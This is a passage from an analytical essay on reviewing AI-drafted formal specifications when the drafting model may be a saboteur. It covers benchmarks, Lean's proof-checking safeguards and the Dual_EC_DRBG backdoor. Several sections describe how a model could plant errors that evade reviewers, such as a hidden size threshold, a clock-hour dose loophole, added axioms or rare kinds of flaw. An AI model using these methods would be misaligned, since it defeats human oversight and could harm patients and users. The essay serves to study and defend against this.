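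A specification can also be short because it leaves decisions open. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) uses a 926-word specification of a coding agent, written in ordinary language, and recommends staying under 1,500 words so that a person can read the whole text in fifteen minutes. It also recommends treating any behaviour the text doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. That is reasonable with a cooperative programmer, but an untrusted one could do anything the text leaves undefined without violating the specification.

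Another advantage is that one example is enough to show that a specification is wrong. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike says that he would find it much easier to judge a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it himself. The same is true of errors in specifications. Few people would think of testing a sorting specification on [2, 1, 1], but anybody can see that [1, 2, 2] is not its sorted form. This helps only if somebody finds the example, and a failed search doesn't show that there is none.

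Comparing programs written from the same specification can turn up examples of what it permits without anyone having to guess them. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and looking for differences in how their programs behave. If both programs meet the specification but behave differently, the specification permits both behaviours, and a person can judge whether both are acceptable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both writers may have filled a gap in the specification in the same sensible way, and a dishonest model that later writes the real program could fill it differently.

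Finally, a reviewer doesn't have to invent the formalism. Someone who would never have thought of using multisets can read a one-sentence explanation and recognise that they fit the problem. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example of a task that takes long to solve and little time to check. Specifications are harder to check than sudoku, though, because the rules of sudoku are short, complete and well known. Wei also cites a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build and a visitor a moment to try out. In that moment the visitor can see that photos load, but can't confirm that the site keeps private photos private.

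A model's draft saves a reviewer more work when the formalism is hard to invent. Donaldson quotes a classic article by Hall, which holds that the mathematics for specification is easy and that any practising engineer should know it. If Hall is right, a draft saves little, since people could write their own. Donaldson found writing specifications harder than that, and one of his projects shows that reviewing them can also require invention. The project concerned SPIR-V, a standard intermediate language for programs that run on graphics processors. Its rules on branching and looping had long been ambiguous and in places differed from what their designers intended. Donaldson's group and experts at Google built a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, the test suites, a validation tool and the experts' own judgement. Each disagreement meant that the formal model,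 the source it was compared with, or both were wrong. The designers knew what they wanted and had the text, but resolving the discrepancies still took a separate formal model. To state the rules accurately, the group invented a new concept that made them far simpler, and SPIR-V has since adopted the new version.

### Reasons to doubt it

Many programmers hold that a sufficiently detailed specification is code, which would make checking it as hard as checking code. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), by Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, makes the case with Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and said that any coding agent could build the program from it. The specification is one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, and much of it is database fields, formulas and pseudocode. When Gonzalez had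 Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After fixes, it ran without error messages but made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

The result of that test depends as much on the model as on the document, and the document is prose, not a formal specification. The pseudocode is harder to dismiss. Under one rule, the program waits 10 seconds after a failure, then doubles the delay with each further failure, up to a limit that is normally five minutes. The shortest way to state this rule is a formula, which is also what a programmer would type into the code.

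*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* objects to the slogan that a detailed enough specification is code. A specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set, so the two differ whenever the set has more than one member. A specification also doesn't have to settle everything. If a customer asks for a web page that converts miles to kilometres and would be happy with any reasonable version, the request is detailed enough. A footnote explains that "reasonable" assumes good faith, so a page that also mines cryptocurrency doesn't count. A reviewer can't assume good faith from an untrusted model, and would have to make sure that the specification rules out mining cryptocurrency and everything else a cooperative programmer would never do.

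Sorting is a counterexample to the slogan, because its specification fixes the result without giving a method for sorting. Even when a specification is a program, it may be much simpler than the program it specifies. Donaldson's Keystone project, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds, aims to verify the software that runs language models. A transformer, the usual type of language model, computes its next word fragment as a well-defined function of the model's weights and the preceding text. A plain version of that function can serve as the specification for a fast implementation that uses many memory optimizations. Reviewers gain a lot from a specification when the difficulty of a program is in *how* it gets its result, but little when the program is a long list of separate decisions, like Symphony's delays, because the specification has to repeat each one.

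Missing conditions are harder to notice than wrong ones, whatever the specification's length, because the reviewer has no text to examine. Reviewers can often get correct results from an existing program, but to test whether a draft is too weak, they also need wrong results that it should reject. Lahiri recommends using wrong results that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems actually make. This suits honest drafts, but a saboteur can choose a gap that no natural mistake would expose.

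Specifications also refer to parts of the particular program they describe. "Every message to the log first passes through `redact`" is short and sounds good, but to judge it, a reviewer has to know what `redact` removes and whether anything else in the program writes to the log. The sorting specification avoids this problem because the terms "list" and "multiset" mean the same thing in every program. In ordinary business software, most of the nouns in a specification are names that programmers made up, so reviewing one sentence can mean reading a lot of code.

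### The dispute over evaluation and generation

People who work on AI alignment have debated for years on online forums whether evaluation is easier than generation. The question matters because people may want to hand difficult research to AI systems and check the results. Defenders of the claim say evaluation is easier in nearly every field. They argue that a mediocre researcher can recognise a good paper they couldn't have written, and that testing a graphics processor is far easier than building one.

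Critics reply that checking seems easier than writing because people picked problems whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity class NP, for instance, is defined as the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Outside NP, checking can be harder than writing. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops. Defenders answer that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every program, and can reject any that doesn't obviously stop or require a proof with it.

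A reviewer of specifications has only part of that defence. They can and should send back an obscure draft, but they can't insist on a proof that a draft is faithful, because no such proof exists. The draft that accepts [1, 2, 2] for [2, 1, 1] isn't obscure, so a reviewer who sends back only what looks doubtful could miss its error.

Deliberate deception is the critics' main counterexample. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write C code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. One defender claimed that decent engineers could catch almost all the entries with tests, syntax highlighting and basic compiler warnings. Another found the tricks easy to recognise once somebody had pointed them out. A critic could not tell what was going on in the 2008 winning entries and doubted that such tools would help much. None of the three cited an experiment on whether people can tell underhanded code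 from honest code, and the critic said they would like to see one.

The critic also mentioned Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency helped develop, and said that its bias took more than five years to come out. This case is more relevant here than the contest because the weakness was in the published standard, so a program could implement the standard perfectly and still be insecure.

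Critics and defenders both accept that finding a hidden flaw can be much harder than recognising one. They disagree about what to conclude from the fact that few people have seen flaws that remain hard to recognise after somebody points them out. The critics say this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because nobody would notice them if they were common. The defenders suggest looking for intermediate cases, which take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack that the alleged flaw would allow. Similarly, someone could show that a specification is flawed by writing a program that provably meets it but does something plainly wrong. This works if people can agree on what is plainly wrong, as they can for sorting a list but perhaps not for a rule against causing harm.

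The defenders also say that delegation doesn't require catching everything. They point out that companies cope with fraud because dishonest employees run a real risk of being caught and dismissed. That seems right for a stream of routine work. But if every reviewer misses a single gap in a safety specification, a program can be proved to meet the specification and still be unsafe, and the model that writes the program may be able to exploit the gap. On the whole, the defenders are right that refuting a draft is easier than writing one, but the critics are right that this doesn't extend to certifying that a draft is correct.

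### When checking is easier

Writing a specification requires deciding what the system should and shouldn't do and expressing those decisions formally. A reviewer can leave the formal expression to the model but not the decisions, because then they would be comparing the draft with itself. A model can still help with the decisions. In the banking study, it proposed correct properties that the author hadn't stated. But it also sometimes silently dropped whole sections once the specifications grew past a few pages, and an author without their own list of requirements would have had trouble noticing.

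Reviewers should write down in ordinary language, before they see the draft, which results the system must never produce. They can then find omissions by comparing the draft with their list, which is easier than noticing what is missing from the draft alone. Making the list takes most of the thinking needed to write the specification but almost none of the formal skill. Checking is therefore easier than writing if reading the formal text, with all its definitions, takes less work than composing it. It usually does for sorting or for a cryptographic algorithm with a published standard, but for a program like Symphony the saving may be close to nothing.

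The reviewer also needs individual behaviours to be easy to judge, and errors to show up in cases somebody will try. Donaldson cites the *small scope hypothesis*, that most defects in a model show up in some small example. All the faults his group found in SPIR-V's rules did, and so do the errors in the sorting drafts. Counting the empty list, there are 15 lists of at most three elements made from the numbers 1 and 2. If a person writes down the correct result for each, a machine can test the drafts on every pairing of the 15 inputs with the 15 possible results. Those 225 pairs are enough to expose every wrong draft in the table.

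However, the hypothesis is about mistakes, and a drafter who knows about it can deliberately write a flaw that small examples don't reveal. The condition `|a| < 1000 ==> multiset(s) == multiset(a)` is correct on every small example but doesn't constrain `s` at all when `a` has 1000 or more elements. Most reviewers would question the number 1000 if they saw it in the postcondition, but they might never see it if the drafter put it inside a definition called `SameElements`.

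## How accurate model-written specifications are

An honest author has no reason to put the number 1000 into a condition for sorting, but most faults look less suspicious. A careless model and a dishonest one could each fail to account for repeated values and produce the same text. What a reviewer can infer from such a fault depends on how often honest models make the same mistake.

A faulty draft is weaker evidence of sabotage when honest models make more mistakes. Suppose reviewers think there is a 1% chance that a model is sabotaging its specifications, and that a saboteur would put a fault into every draft. Finding a fault in one draft raises the chance of sabotage to about 50% if an honest model gets one draft in a hundred wrong, but only to about 3% if it gets one in three wrong. A patient saboteur would also leave most drafts alone. If sabotage raised a model's share of faulty drafts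 from 33% to 34%, reviewers would have to check about 9,000 drafts before the rise exceeded two standard errors.

Studies from 2026 suggest that the share of model-written specifications that are wrong is closer to one in three than one in a hundred. Nobody told the models to deceive, so their mistakes are presumably unintentional. None of the studies covers the strongest models available in October 2026.

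### Contest problems

Agarwal and colleagues built Verus-SpecGym from 581 problems on the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each problem describes the possible inputs and the required output in ordinary language. The model has to turn this description into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It can run Verus and try its draft on three sample cases, within a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

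Hidden tests then check whether the draft accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and whether it rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The wrong outputs come from successful "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. The broken program's answer is a realistic mistake that a good postcondition has to reject. An average problem has 55 wrong outputs, 21 invalid inputs, and about 80 each of valid inputs and correct outputs. For each test, the evaluator first tries to prove with Verus that the draft accepts or rejects the case. If that fails, it compiles the draft into a program and runs it. A draft fails if it wrongly accepts or rejects even one case.

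| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (best open-weight model) | 29.1% | 25.5% |

The top three models were among the strongest in early 2026. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex drafts that accepted every correct example also accepted an incorrect one, and tests with only correct examples would have missed this. Adding more tests could lower the scores in the last column but not raise them.

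Some faulty drafts don't compile, so they would never reach a reviewer. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 527 drafts that compiled, and 191 of those (36%) failed the tests. When Agarwal and colleagues asked the same model to judge these 527 drafts, it approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed.

Drafts were faulty more often on harder problems. Gemini's score fell from 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on some of the hardest. But a model can often solve a problem that it can't specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model wrote a working Python program for 153 of them.

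One of the contest problems shows how this can happen (though it has many correct outputs, so it isn't among the 187). The task is to divide all the whole numbers in a given range into pairs whose members have no common factor except 1. A program can do this without computing any factors by pairing consecutive numbers, which never share a factor above 1, but a specification has to define what a common factor is. GPT-5.3-Codex's draft required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even, so for the range 3 to 6 it accepts the pair (3, 6).

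In another problem, the program has to pick four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible $P^2/S$, where $P$ is the perimeter and $S$ the area. GPT-5.3-Codex's draft required a rectangle but didn't require the smallest $P^2/S$. Both drafts are too weak, and a saboteur could have written either.

Attempting the proof would reveal other faults. In one problem, the input is guaranteed to have at least $n-1$ of the $n$ given rectangles sharing a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both left this guarantee out of the precondition, and without it a correct program can't be proved correct. For a different problem, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers, while Opus found a simpler one that worked.

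GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues ran it three times on all 581 problems, and it passed between 55.9% and 57.8% of them each time. It passed at least once on 75.6% of the problems but all three times on only 34.8%. On about two problems in five, it therefore wrote both a draft that passed and a draft that failed. A reviewer can't conclude that a faulty draft was deliberate just because the model is able to write a correct one.

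### Issues in real software

Contest problems state their requirements unusually clearly. *SWE-Proof* instead uses 500 reported issues from real Python projects, and tests Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the Claude in Verus-SpecGym. In the part that tests specification writing, the model gets the issue and the project's code, and has to write specifications for the functions that need to change and an implementation that verifies.

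Three model auditors then look for faults in the specification, running trial implementations through the verifier. A specification passes if a majority of the auditors accept it on each of five criteria. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, a verifier for Python, 60.0% with Velvet, a verification language built on Lean, and 61.4% with Lean itself, for an average of 56%. Because the auditors are also models, these figures are estimates and could be too high or too low.

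Most of the rejected specifications were incomplete. On average, 42.5% of all specifications left part of the required behaviour unconstrained, typically because a fix affects several functions and the model had described only some of them. Line-by-line reading can't reveal this kind of gap, which is the only kind that *SWE-Proof* calls a failure of faithfulness. The model did much better on the functions it did describe. Only 3.9% of specifications allowed a faulty version of such a function to verify, while 13.1% ruled out the intended behaviour.

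*SWE-Proof* also measures whether specifications help the model fix the code. Without a specification, Opus resolved 85.0% of the issues, meaning that its fix passed the project's hidden tests. When it had to write its own specification and verify against it, the rate was about the same, between 83.8% and 85.6%. When it was given a correct specification, it resolved 95.1% on average. *SWE-Proof* concludes that writing the specification is the bottleneck.

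That seems broadly right, but the supplied specifications were not only correct but also written by models that could see the official fix and the hidden tests. They then had to pass a series of mechanical and model-run checks. Real issues are often vague, and some of the gain probably comes from answering questions that no drafter could have answered from the issue alone. Telling Opus only which functions and files to change raised its score to 88.2%.

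A specification in structured prose raised resolution further, to 97.8%, so formality can't explain the gain on this measure. Under stricter scoring, the prose group fell to 80.0% while the formal groups stayed near 94%. But the tests differed. The formal groups had to prove their programs correct against the supplied specification, whereas for the prose group a model searched for inputs on which the new fix and the official one behave differently. That search is demanding, and cut the score of fixes Opus wrote without a specification from 85.0% to 58.2%.

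A successful proof was weak evidence that the specification was good. In one setting, Opus had to resolve the issue, prove its implementation correct against its own specification, and submit a fix that matched the implementation. It did all of this for 84.0% to 85.4% of the issues. But auditors, who saw neither the fixes nor the test results, rejected 50.5% of the specifications Opus had written for issues it resolved and 92.3% of those for issues it didn't. Misreading an issue would spoil both the specification and the fix, which may explain the difference.

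### When the drafter also sees faulty code

People often want a specification for code that already exists, without knowing whether the code is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this case with 1,403 C programs, 500 correct and 903 faulty, that contestants had written for 500 contest problems. The model receives the requirement and the program, but no information about whether the program is correct. It writes a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tries to prove that the program meets it.

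If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. But a proof can fail for other reasons, so Wang and colleagues also ran each program on up to 40 test cases to see which results the specification accepted. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the models' thinking mode turned off, so the models can probably do better than this:

| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
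|---|---|---|---|
| Specification isn't valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Proof fails, specification fits the requirement | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Proof fails, specification is wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Proof succeeds, specification follows the faulty code | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Proof succeeds, specification is merely weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model wrote a specification that fits the requirement and exposes the fault for only about a quarter of the programs. The most dangerous cases are the 185 (about 7% of the total) in which the proof succeeded despite the fault. In 111 of these, the code led the model to specify the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to expose the fault.

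It isn't clear how the test runs behind these labels could separate most misled specifications from weak ones, because running a program that provably meets a specification can't violate anything in it except the precondition. But people also read 150 of the specifications and found a similar split, with 48 misled and 27 weak.

Results on the 500 correct programs show that a model can easily get a proof by copying the code. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure that starts as a single cell and, at each step, gains every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote the same formula as the postcondition. The proof succeeded at once, and would have done so even if the formula had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined the number of cells step by step. This specification is closer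 to the requirement, but it counts as a failure because Frama-C couldn't prove that the definition agrees with the formula.

Across the three models, 22.7% of specifications for correct programs verified when the model saw only the code, 18.5% when it saw the code and the requirement, and 9.3% when it saw the requirement and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). Developers who choose specifications based on whether they verify may therefore favour specifications that copy the code.

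Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their drafts after each proof attempt. On faulty programs, GPT-5.5 fell from 256 successes to 251 out of 903, while the other two models improved. GPT-5.5's drop could easily be chance, but Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that revision can pull a specification towards faulty code.

An obvious precaution is to have the model write the specification before it sees any code. The 9.3% counts against this less than it seems to, because it partly reflects loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and that the verifier needs for its proof. Nobody can write these without seeing the loop. A project could freeze a precondition and postcondition written from the requirement alone, then show the model the code so it can add the invariants. Faulty code could then no longer change what the program has to achieve.

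### Other languages and older models

Two studies of older models report much lower scores, but neither score is a good estimate of how many drafts are faithful. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave six models 164 small programming problems, each with a correct program, and had them write specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The newest of these models date from late 2025.

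Yang and colleagues accept a draft if it compiles and passes two checks, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the prover. The prover must prove that the draft accepts every correct example, about 756 per problem, and must fail to prove that the draft accepts any of ten wrong outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's own drafts had the highest pass rate, at 28.0%, compared with 15.2% for GPT-5, 14.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

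Specifications by human experts scored only 30.5% on the same test. Experienced researchers spent several person-weeks writing and cross-checking them, so most are presumably correct, and most of their failures must come from the prover. As Yang and colleagues stress, a failed proof doesn't show that a specification is faulty. The best model's score of 28.0% suggests that it came close to the experts on this test. Some of its failures were due to faulty drafts, since 22% of them didn't compile.

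At least one model passed on 59 problems and the experts passed on 50, but both passed on only 29. About 18 would overlap if the two sets of successes were unrelated, so models and experts tended to pass on the same problems. Yang and colleagues instead emphasize the differences, which they see as a sign that models and people have complementary strengths. The differences may also arise partly because the prover handles some ways of writing a specification better than others. For example, it did much worse on versions of the experts' specifications without recursive functions. For 9 of the 29 shared problems, it proved that the expert's specification and the model's were equivalent. For 3 more, it proved one direction of the equivalence, and a manual check found that those specifications were equivalent too.

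Every draft that accepted all the correct examples also rejected all ten wrong outputs. The problems are simple, so perhaps few of those drafts were too weak. But most of the wrong outputs probably came from small changes to correct programs, and the hacks in Verus-SpecGym may be a harder test.

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications, mostly of distributed systems, with four ways of prompting. With the prompt that did best on syntax, 26.6% of the drafts were valid TLA+. With the prompt that did best on model checking, 8.6% passed a check of their possible states. The other three prompts scored zero on that check because of technical errors such as missing files, so those zeros don't measure the quality of the drafts. Bisharat and colleagues call passing the check "semantic correctness", but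 the model checker only compares a specification with the properties listed for it, so a specification can pass because those properties are weak.

Performance varied widely between models. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 passed the model check on 14 of the 26 tasks, which made up a quarter of all the passes, and did better than the 70-billion-parameter version. Bisharat and colleagues also tried five proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but with only one of the four prompts.

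These TLA+ results are weak evidence about newer models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the bug-hunting system Specula produced TLA+ specifications good enough to find real bugs. Language matters even for a strong model, since Opus 4.8 passed *SWE-Proof*'s audit 15 percentage points more often with Lean than with Nagini. But in Verus-SpecGym, where every model used the same language, the best and worst models were 56 points apart. Newer models will therefore probably make fewer honest mistakes, which would make a fault stronger evidence of sabotage if reviewers can still find it.

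## Where a deliberate error in a specification can sit

Reviewers looking for a planted error need to check more than the line that states the safety limit. A specification also contains assumptions and definitions, and in a proof assistant it depends on axioms and settings. An error in any of these can leave that line looking right.

Take a drug pump that must never deliver more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes. Let time run in whole minutes from midnight, and let `delivered(s, e)` be the number of milligrams the pump delivers from minute `s` up to but not including minute `e`. One line then states the requirement:

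```
ensures forall t :: delivered(t, t + 60) <= 10
```

Whatever minute `t` one starts from, the next 60 minutes contain at most 10 mg. Now suppose that a model's draft limits the dose "in any clock hour" instead:

```
ensures forall t :: t % 60 == 0 ==> delivered(t, t + 60) <= 10
```

The added condition requires `t` to be a multiple of 60, so the draft covers only periods that start on the hour. A pump that delivers 10 mg at 12:59 and another 10 mg at 13:00 satisfies the draft, because the doses fall in different clock hours. The patient gets 20 mg within two minutes. The draft misses the 59 periods that start between 12:01 and 12:59, all of which contain both doses.

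Every clock hour is a period of 60 minutes, so the draft, though too weak, permits everything the requirement permits, and a correct pump would verify against it. Daily totals wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both versions allow 240 mg between one midnight and the next.

The draft still limits the dose in any 60-minute period to 20 mg, because such a period overlaps at most two clock hours. If the proof covers every message the pump can receive, it also shows that no intruder can take full control of the pump over the hospital network, because an intruder with full control could deliver 30 mg in one clock hour. But these guarantees don't protect a patient for whom 20 mg is a fatal dose.

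### Other places to look

The clock-hour draft narrows a *quantifier*, the "for every" that sets which cases a condition covers. The table shows other ways to spoil the pump's specification, each with a single change. The examples are crude so that each kind of error is easy to recognise.

| Kind of defect | Toy example | What can now get through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed precondition | The limit applies only in automatic mode | Any dose in manual mode |
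| Missing postcondition | The pump has two drug lines, and the limit covers one | Any dose through the other line |
| Weakened postcondition | At most 10 mg, *or* the alarm is sounding | Any dose, with the alarm on |
| Vacuity | One assumption says that each dose is at most 10, another that it is at least 500 | Everything, since no dose fits both |
| Altered quantifier | `exists t` instead of `forall t` | Any overdose, if some other hour is safe |
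| Altered constant | `t + 6` instead of `t + 60` | 100 mg in an hour |
| Redefined term | `delivered` rounds each dose down to whole milligrams | Any number of 0.9 mg doses |
| Added axiom | "The motor can't pump more than 10 mg in an hour" | Whatever the real motor can pump |
| Skipped check | A setting makes the verifier accept the pump's code unread | Whatever the code does |

Some of these changes could be right. Doctors may want to exceed the limit by hand in an emergency, in which case the narrowed precondition is correct and the requirement was badly worded. Only someone who knows what the pump is for can decide this.

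Gaps also occur in specifications that experts wrote with no intention to deceive. In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji (2023) used mutation testing on two open-source projects that use formal verification. Ji found 16 gaps in the Diem payment system. The developers fixed 13, and the other three proved harmless. Ji confirmed another 21 in Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

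Vacuity is obvious in the table because the contradictory assumptions are next to each other. In a long specification they may be pages apart, and each may look sensible. For example, someone thinking in micrograms could have written the 500. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute warns other Lean users that an AI could make a proof look believable with something as simple as inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. He adds that such tricks have been rare so far.

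When the error is in the definition of a term such as `delivered`, the `ensures` line is identical to the one in a faithful specification. A reviewer has to check that definition, then the definition of every name it uses, and so on until only terms with a settled meaning remain. In Lean, the reviewer also has to check symbols, because users can extend the notation and a file could give a familiar symbol an unfamiliar meaning.

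### Axioms, definitions and the proof checker

Someone who reads only the pump's `ensures` line sees little of the trusted base it depends on. Lean's reference manual describes ways to examine that base. It distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The checks address the first and become stricter as trust in the proof's author declines, and under its rules unreviewed AI output counts as malicious.

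For everyday work, Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks appear even if the proof relies on another theorem that nobody has proved. People who want to postpone a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean then treats the unproved statement as an axiom. (Other proof assistants have similar features. In ACL2, a "trust tag" makes the user responsible for the soundness of whatever follows.)

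Another command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Three standard axioms are harmless. Any further entry means that a proof is missing, that compiled code did a calculation the kernel hasn't checked, or that somebody added an axiom. An added axiom is effectively part of the specification. For example, if somebody adds the axiom "The motor can't pump more than 10 mg in an hour", somebody has to check it against the machine. If two axioms contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, including that the pump is safe. Rute reckons that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The list doesn't include assumptions written into the theorem's statement, so a reviewer has to look for those there.

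Lean files can also run programs while Lean builds them, and a malicious program could add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored proofs. But it can't help if the program has changed how Lean interprets the theorem's statement, or has taken over the user's computer.

The strictest check fixes the statement in advance. Somebody writes the theorem without a proof in a trusted file, and the untrusted party submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, comparator then works as follows:

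1. It builds both files in a sandbox that restricts what they can change, and exports the results.
2. It checks that the theorem, with every definition its statement uses, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. It replays the proof in Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, in an independent one called nanoda.

A prover that redefined `delivered` would fail at the second step. But comparator doesn't check whether the trusted file is right. If a model drafted that file and nobody noticed the clock hours, comparator would confirm that the proof establishes the clock-hour limit. People therefore have to review the trusted file, and everything it imports, before they lock it.

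A trusted file can also leave a definition for the prover to fill in, and then even a correct theorem may not be enough. The documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, by supplying a statement and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover could supply the hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Lean's developers say that another reviewer, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

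The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two errors in it within a week, either of which could make it accept a proof of anything. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the release notes (Lean 2026) it posed no threat to users of comparator. Ramana Kumar found the other, which did affect comparator, according to the next release notes (Lean 2026). Nanoda didn't have the same error, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's error and an unrelated one in nanoda. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* gives the time from report to fix as one hour.

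Checking a proof with more kernels makes such an attack harder, because a false proof has to get past all of them. In its slides, Lean (2026) lists several kernels and points out that a disagreement between two of them exposes errors that neither would reveal alone. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a kernel written in Lean itself, which lets people also prove properties of the checker. It can check all of Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel.

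Errors outside the kernel also matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The proof exploits a flaw in a function for cutting up text. Trail of Bits found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

### Accident and intent

An honest engineer could easily have written the clock-hour draft. The simplest way to program the limit is a counter that resets on the hour, and an engineer thinking of that counter might specify what it does. A saboteur could write the same line on purpose, and a reviewer could not tell from the line whether the error was deliberate.

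Because a saboteur chooses the error, a detection rate measured on honest mistakes can badly overstate the protection against sabotage. Let $f_k$ be the share of honest mistakes that are of kind $k$, and $d_k$ the rate at which reviewers detect that kind. A trial on honest mistakes measures the average, $\sum_k f_k d_k$. Suppose that 95% of honest mistakes are of kinds that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 5% are of a kind they catch 10% of the time. The average is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, but reviewers would catch only 10% of the errors planted by a saboteur who always used the second kind.

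Real saboteurs may not know what reviewers miss, and a clumsy one's errors could be caught more often than an honest author's. But whatever error the saboteur chooses, reviewers can count only on the lowest $d_k$ among the errors that would serve the saboteur's purpose. They seldom know this rate. In the example, a trial with 100 honest faults would contain about five of the dangerous kind, too few to measure how often reviewers catch them.

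A review of a draft therefore only has to determine whether the draft is faithful, not whether an error in it was deliberate. The clock-hour line has to be removed, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. Intent matters to the people who decide whether to keep using the model, and they need evidence from outside the draft, such as whether the model's faults across many drafts tend to favour the same outcome.

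Reviewers who suspect sabotage should search the rest of the draft harder, since a saboteur may have planted more than one error. But if they require proof of intent before rejecting a faulty draft, they will approve nearly everything a careful saboteur writes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came close to requiring such proof in the case of a random-number generator.

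### Dual_EC_DRBG

In June 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for cryptography. The basic requirement for such a generator is that nobody can predict its output from its other output. Cryptographers widely suspect that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which supplied the method, planted a weakness in it.

The weakness is in two constants, $P$ and $Q$. They are points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and hence multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number $s$. It outputs most of the first coordinate of the point $sQ$, then takes the first coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number. Working back from $sQ$ to $s$ is infeasible. But suppose somebody knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain, that person can try all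 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits missing from the output and so recover the point $R = sQ$. (The first coordinate fits two points, but either will do.) Multiplying by $d$ gives

$$dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,$$

which reveals the next secret number and with it all later output. Anyone who made $Q$ by multiplying $P$ by a number of their own can easily compute $d$. Nobody else can, and the published text is the same whether or not the designer kept the number.

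Reviewers noticed problems before the standard came out. At a public workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson presented slides on the method that discussed a bias in its output. That October, John Kelsey of NIST asked him where $Q$ came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating it, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't understood why it mattered.

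By January 2005 two researchers at Certicom had discovered the attack. They apparently didn't tell the American standards body ANSI, which was working on the same text, but Kelsey says that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told ANSI about it later that year. Certicom applied for patents, and its application became public in July 2006, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

Meanwhile Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper in March 2006 showing that the bias was stronger than the slides had suggested. Two other cryptographers improved his attack in May and called the generator insecure. NIST published it in June with the bias intact. (The critic in the debate about evaluation who said that the bias took more than five years to come out was therefore mistaken.)

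A revision in March 2007 made the weakness more useful to attackers. Under the 2006 text, users could mix extra data into the secret number, which often blocked the attack. The revision added a step that let the attack work again if the attacker could guess the extra data. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the secret number. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and more efficient way to do that without restoring the attack.

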